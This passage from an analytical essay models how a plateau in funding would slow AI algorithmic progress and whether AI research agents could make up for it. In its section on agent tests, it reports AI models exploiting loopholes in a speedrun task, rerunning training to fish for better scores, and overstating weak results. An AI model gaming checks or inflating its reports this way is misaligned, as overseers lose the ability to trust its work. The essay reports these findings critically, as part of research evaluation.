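The claim is right for the boom if λ is close to 1. If experiment compute also grows as fast as compute spending at Anthropic and OpenAI, three- to fourfold a year, the half-life is six to eight months. But the half-life depends on the growth rate after the change, and it is much longer if λ is as low as it was for Stockfish.

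| Yearly growth in research effort after the change | Half-life if λ is 1 | Half-life if λ is 0.39, as for Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 6 months | 15 months |
| Threefold | 8 months | 19 months |
| 1.7-fold (half the growth rate of tripling) | 15 months | 3.2 years |
| 1.2-fold | 3.8 years | 9.7 years |

The early part of the fall is quicker than these half-lives imply, which partly rescues the claim. Even so, efficiency keeps some benefit from the years of faster growth. Compared with an instant slowdown, it ends up higher by a factor that approaches

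(old growth rate / new growth rate)^(1/β).

If growth in compute halves, this factor is 2 when β is 1 and 4 when β is 0.5. With r at 1 and compute growing 1.7-fold a year, effective compute grows threefold a year, so the extra efficiency equals about 8 months of progress when β is 1 and 15 months when β is 0.5. A model that leaves out the transition will overstate the delay by up to that much, and by more if the slowdown is steeper. If such a model predicts a four-year delay to month-long tasks, the actual delay might be three years or less.

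The approximation fails in a true plateau, because it implies that the time horizon would stop growing if R&D compute did. With the transition included, efficiency would still rise 12-fold or 42-fold in ten years. At a γ of 0.45, that would lengthen the time horizon by a factor of about 3 to 5.5, which is very slow by recent standards.

For simplicity, the rule ignores the delay between buying chips and releasing a better model. This delay would also make the slowdown arrive later than the forecast suggests, but diminishing gains from training compute would make the slowdown worse. Nobody has measured β or λ for language models well enough to tell which correction is larger.

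### Slower growth in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects growth in staff and computing power to slow, though it doesn't assume a plateau. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy as possible reasons. The model uses the same research equation as Whitfill and colleagues, but its research effort combines experiment compute, coding labour and *research taste*, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.

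By default, people and computing power are slight complements in this model, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87. Extra experiment compute also has diminishing returns, so doubling it counts as an increase of only 57%, before accounting for any shortage of labour.

The forecasters' earlier model left out much of this. With median settings, it predicted that AI would be able to replace a leading lab's programmers, and work much faster than they do, in January 2027. The new model moved this date to December 2031. Slower growth in the leading lab's staff and computing power accounted for about one year of the five-year delay, and including experiment compute as an input accounted for about another.

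Giving AI assistance a smaller effect accounted for two more years. Part of this change corrected a mistake about diminishing returns. The old model implicitly assumed that AI tools that permanently doubled the speed of research would permanently double the growth rate of efficiency, which is true only if β is zero. If β is above zero, a one-off doubling of research effort raises the growth rate at first, but the effect fades.

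In this model, a realistic slowdown in inputs matters about as much as leaving out experiments, and less than overestimating what AI assistance can do. But that slowdown is mild before 2031. A plateau starting in 2028 would presumably have a larger effect, especially if automation arrived late.

The model's later projections give some idea of the slowdown. In its default version at the end of 2025, one setting of its coding forecast put 2.7 years between fully automated coding and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A setting that delayed automated coding until 2040 lengthened the gap to just over four years. One of the modellers guessed that this was because compute would be growing more slowly by then. Changing a different setting to give almost the same date for automated coding produced the same gap, which supports the guess, though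 the settings may also affect the gap in other ways.

Slower growth in inputs also makes the forecast less certain. The AI Futures Project expects compute and staff to grow more slowly further in the future, so its later dates are spread over more years. If AI doesn't reach a milestone while inputs are still growing fast, it will take longer to reach it afterward.

The projections for staff and compute are out of date. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) acknowledges that nobody had revised them since December 2025 and that one forecaster had come to expect more capital expenditure than the model assumed. The model's projected slowdown may therefore begin too early.

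### What a cut in computing power would do

In a change that matters more for a plateau, the August update made the model simulate the training of the leading lab's best AI, because a lab that discovers a better algorithm has to spend computing power on training before any AI benefits from it. This also let the forecasters estimate the effects of policies that take computing power away from AI development.

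How much a delay in training slows progress depends greatly on whether research continues. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) put the median resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at only two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low. The lab's researchers would keep finding better methods during those weeks, and the postponed run could use them.

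Limits on research cause much longer delays. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting AI companies to using 15% of their computing power to improve capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. The intelligence explosion is the period of very rapid progress that they expect once AI systems do most of the research. In their example, a company initially uses 64% of its computing power to improve capabilities, so the cap would reduce that share by about three-quarters.

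Another calculation from 2026, using a modified version of the same model, compares a lab whose labour and computing power have stopped growing with one that freezes at a tenth of the computing power for experiments, AI researchers and training. The smaller lab takes about six times as long to cover the same range of capability, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the cut came two years before AI could do all of a lab's coding, the median would be about five times as long.

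Effective compute is usually defined as training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, but this formula is misleading when computing power suddenly falls. If the training compute term drops to a tenth, the formula implies that the lab's best model immediately loses most of its ability, even though the lab still has the model. If the term stays the same, the formula treats all earlier training as if it had used each new algorithm, so the cut looks almost harmless.

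The calculation avoids both errors by adding up effective compute over time:

effective compute gained this year = training compute used this year × current algorithmic efficiency

Right after the cut, the smaller lab progresses at a tenth of the normal pace. It then recovers part of the loss, because taking longer to reach each level of capability gives it more time to find better algorithms and get more out of its limited training. If it ends up six times slower, its algorithms at any given level of capability are about 1.7 times as efficient as the larger lab's were.

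The equations lead to a formula for the slowdown (N). If the cut reduces research effort by a factor of k, then:

N = (k × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

If research depends almost entirely on experiment compute, with the model's default exponent of 0.65, cutting that compute tenfold reduces research effort by a factor of about 4.5. Algorithmic progress then slows by a factor N of 5.9 if β is 0.5 and 6.7 if β is 1. N would approach ten if better algorithms were extremely hard to find, and would equal the 4.5-fold fall in research effort if they never became harder to find.

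Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. The effect of experiment compute on research is also uncertain, because the forecasters estimated it by polling AI researchers. The calculation may understate the smaller lab's losses, because it treats all training as one continuous run. A lab that had to restart training from scratch to use a new design would lose much more.

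A funding plateau involves no such cut, so the factor of six doesn't apply, but the same way of counting does change the timing. Suppose training compute has been growing fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, and then training compute and research effort both stop growing. With β at 1, the usual product of training compute and efficiency grows 2.1-fold in the first year and 1.5-fold in the second. If the lab keeps training the same model, effective compute grows almost fivefold in the first year and 2.4-fold in the second.

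The difference arises because, after years of fourfold growth, one more year at the peak rate uses more training compute than all earlier years combined. A lab that can keep building on its existing model would therefore see capabilities rise quickly for about a year after its budget levelled off, even as its algorithmic progress slowed.

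## Could AI systems do the research that new hires no longer do?

A lab whose payroll has stopped growing can still put more AI systems to work on research. This AI labour (K) could in principle keep research effort rising without new hires, but it runs on chips that the lab pays for from the same flat budget. The paths for flat research effort, on which algorithmic efficiency grows 12-fold or 42-fold in ten years, do not account for added AI labour.

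### A workforce that runs on chips

*Inference* means running a trained model. An AI agent that writes code or plans an experiment uses computing power for inference as long as it works. A lab with a fixed stock of chips can therefore run more agents only if it takes chips from experiments, training or customers, or if each agent needs less computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a simple way to count this workforce:

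effective AI researchers = K × C^γ

Here K is the inference compute that the lab uses for research, C is the capability of its models, and γ measures how well a better model makes up for having fewer copies. If K stops growing, the workforce grows only as models improve. More efficient software has the same effect as extra chips, because a lab that halves the computing power each agent needs can run twice as many agents.

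Running more AI agents can't always make up for limits on what those agents can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency as the research output per unit of computing power on those tasks. Greater efficiency is like adding more AI researchers, but it doesn't help with tasks that no AI can do. If AI does half the work on a project instantly and people do the other half at their old pace, the project takes half as long as before, however many agents the lab runs. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) likewise argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the remaining bottlenecks are.

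Labs have recently expanded AI labour much faster than their budgets by moving chips from other uses to running AI. The share of OpenAI's research compute that runs its coding models rose 100-fold, doubling about every four weeks, which fits Epoch AI's estimate of growth in the value of agent use there. But a share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less and can't rise 100-fold again. A similar shift could give a lab a burst of AI labour after its budget levelled off, but many of the chips would probably come from experiments.

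### When would the loop sustain itself?

Suppose a lab with fixed staff and chips raises its algorithmic efficiency by 1%. Its next model is more capable and adds to research effort, which leads to further efficiency gains. Progress speeds up if those further gains exceed 1% and slows down if they are smaller.

Cunningham and colleagues express this condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three terms:

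returns to research (r) × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many benchmarks into one score. In Epoch AI's data, the score rises by about 6.5 points when the natural logarithm of training compute rises by 1. Tripling compute therefore adds about seven points, and one point takes about 17% more compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise the score just as extra compute does, so the third term is 6.5. With r equal to 1, they can solve for the middle term, x:

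1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 0.15

Each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual effect, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025. Studies at that time had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work, and one METR experiment found that it made programmers less productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point.

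Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In METR's own survey of technical workers, published in May 2026, people reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2–4% per point. The fourfold figure also describes engineers' work, while research depends on experiments too. If staff have a weight of one-third and experiment compute doesn't change, a fourfold increase in what staff get done raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

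An error in r could change the conclusion as easily as an error in the survey. If r were 2, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and an effect of 9% would exceed it. If r were 0.5, the threshold would be 31%. An effect of 3% per point would exceed the threshold only if r were above 5.

The effect is probably growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average since early 2025 can therefore understate what the latest models add. If the gain had risen from twofold to fourfold over only the last four of the 16 points, the effect over those four points would have been about 17% per point, enough to meet the condition.

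They also cite two trends that Anthropic has reported. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though agents can add many lines without adding much research. The second trend, which is more telling, comes from a comparison of research decisions by people and by Claude. Models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

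### What spending on agents suggests

Another way to estimate the middle term is from a lab's budget. If the lab divides its money well, the term equals γ multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to inference for AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues derive a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 from a 2023 report on trading training compute for inference compute. At those values, one more point of capability is worth as much as running 16–35% more copies.

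AI agents would have to account for about half of all research spending to reach the 15% threshold if γ is 0.3, and slightly more than all of it if γ is 0.15. Nobody outside the labs knows their real share. The estimate of γ is out of date and combines two studies of different tasks and models. If it is roughly right, a lab would have to spend much of its research budget on agents before the loop could sustain itself.

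Agents can also find ways to cut the cost of running agents, which creates another feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could start an acceleration even if capability gains alone would not.

METR's evidence suggests that this loop is weak for now. Its researchers had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The researchers estimated from interviews with contributors that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, so additional AI labour of the same quality soon added very little.

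*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar condition, a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. In this model, AI progress can become self-amplifying before it visibly speeds up, and it can be very fast without being self-amplifying. Labs that share improvements may form a self-amplifying system even if no lab would be self-amplifying on its own. The speed of progress before a plateau is therefore a poor guide to whether AI could sustain that progress afterwards.

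### Feedback through the wider economy

The three-term condition assumes that computing power stays fixed, which is reasonable during a funding plateau. At other times, better AI also brings in money for more chips and more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic feedback loop with a technological one, in which progress in one area of research helps the others. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

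In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite. Bottlenecks don't change the result as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

That result doesn't apply to a lab on a flat budget, because the economic loop stops when higher output no longer leads to larger research budgets. But the loop could also end the plateau. Cunningham and colleagues note that it can run through a single company, which spends its revenue from better models on more chips and data. They expect such loops to be slower than the one through software.

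The loops that depend on building things also seem more likely to sustain accelerating progress. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 65% chance that a loop in which AI improves chip technology could do so by itself, and 80% for one in which AI expands chip production, compared with 50% for the software loop. Trammell and Korinek's review of economic models similarly concludes that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, while automating R&D alone might not be. A plateau would restrict investment in new chips and factories, leaving the lab to rely on the software loop, which Forethought considers the least likely to sustain acceleration.

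### How well do AI agents do research?

Researchers at the labs already delegate a great deal of work to AI systems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI says its researchers use Sol throughout development, from debugging training systems to running experiments. The models' text output per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6. OpenAI also says Sol saved its staff several weeks by helping with Luna's post-training, the stages of training after the first. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

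The *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and, in some projects, test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and these decisions are the hardest to check.

Agents do best when a computer can score their work. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image-recognition network to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on a single chip. Claude Fable 5 beat the best existing solution, but it also exploited loopholes in the task. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made marginal changes.

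Owen and Bye (2026) set a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for Epoch AI. They told GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one, and gave each model 3,000 hours of chip time. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. SDPO came from a recent human-written paper that neither AI had seen, and neither could use the internet.

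On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times and left out gains from breaking the rules, Sol achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). If people have to check everything an agent reports, the checking uses up some of the human time that AI labour is meant to save.

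Newer models did better but still did not match the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper in training, and Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding its method. Fable 5 also failed to match the paper when Owen and Bye gave it the full text. The agents evidently had trouble both inventing a new idea and carrying out a known one. SDPO is a demanding standard, though, because it is an idea that worked, and many human researchers with the same chips and the same goal would presumably also have failed.

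*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole research projects. The researchers took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. For each question, they gave an agent running on Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 worth of model use, chip time for experiments and web access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would any conference submission.

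The authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of two and one out of six. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed research directions much like the authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and presented weak negative results as real findings. When AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults the authors later found, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

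Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, neither agent used even half of its $3,000, although the instructions encouraged them to spend the rest, so more inference compute would hardly have helped. METR found much the same with NanoGPT. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. In the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the team adds that even if agents learned better judgement, a lack of computing power or data from real-world experiments could still limit progress.

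These tests show that the agents of mid-2026 could not replace a research team, but they are weaker evidence of how much the agents helped one. A researcher who chooses the question and spots dead ends might benefit greatly from an assistant that does all the engineering. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Owen and Bye say that AI is far from automating AI R&D, but that recent models score much better than models would have a year earlier.

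### Replacement, partial offset or acceleration

F, the product of the three terms, determines how much of the lost growth AI labour could supply. When human staff and chips stop growing, feedback from AI has the same effect as multiplying β in the research equation by (1 − F). The table assumes that r is 1, that efficiency was tripling each year when the plateau began, and that the effect of each extra index point stays constant.

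| Gain in research effort per index point | F | Efficiency after ten years if λ and β are 0.5 | Efficiency after ten years if λ and β are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 42 | 12 |
| 3% | 0.2 | 67 | 17 |
| 9% | 0.6 | About 300 | About 60 |
| 15.4% | 1 | 59,000 | 59,000 |

AI labour **partly offsets** the missing growth whenever F is between 0 and 1. At 9% per point, efficiency after ten years would be five to seven times as high as without AI, but still hundreds of times lower than on the old trend. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts current AI in this range, and the tests of agents are consistent with that. In an August 2025 METR study, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) gave an 8% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and experts gave a 20% chance.

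Efficiency keeps tripling every year on fixed chips only if F is exactly 1, because progress slows below that value and accelerates above it. If AI does all the research labour, labour has a weight of one-third and experiments don't grow, the effective workforce must grow 27-fold every year to sustain the tripling. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven index points a year, which would multiply the workforce by 3 to 8.5 at the estimated values of γ. To supply the rest, the cost of running a given model would have to fall by a factor of three to nine each year.

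Todd considers replacement possible by the early 2030s. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Cunningham and colleagues stress that AI progress could still slow even if AI did all the research, if ideas became harder to find faster than the AI improved. A lab might match the old pace for a while by moving chips from serving customers to research, but it would eventually run out of chips to move.

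**Acceleration.** If F is above 1, progress speeds up even though the lab adds no people or chips. Forethought's 50% estimate for the software loop applies once AI has already automated the research, so the chance that a lab's progress accelerates during a plateau is lower. In the calibration with r at 1, the effect of each index point would have to rise from at most 9% to more than 15% for F to exceed 1.

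Such an acceleration could be brief. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI that improves only one of two processes that a training run needs. If each process uses half the computing power, reducing one's use to almost nothing would at most double overall efficiency. Some algorithms are also near a natural limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can improve by a factor of two at most.

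The gains could also stay narrow. AI might become very good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, without becoming much better at the messier work that most customers need. Algorithmic efficiency would then improve faster while revenue hardly changed, so the funding plateau could continue.
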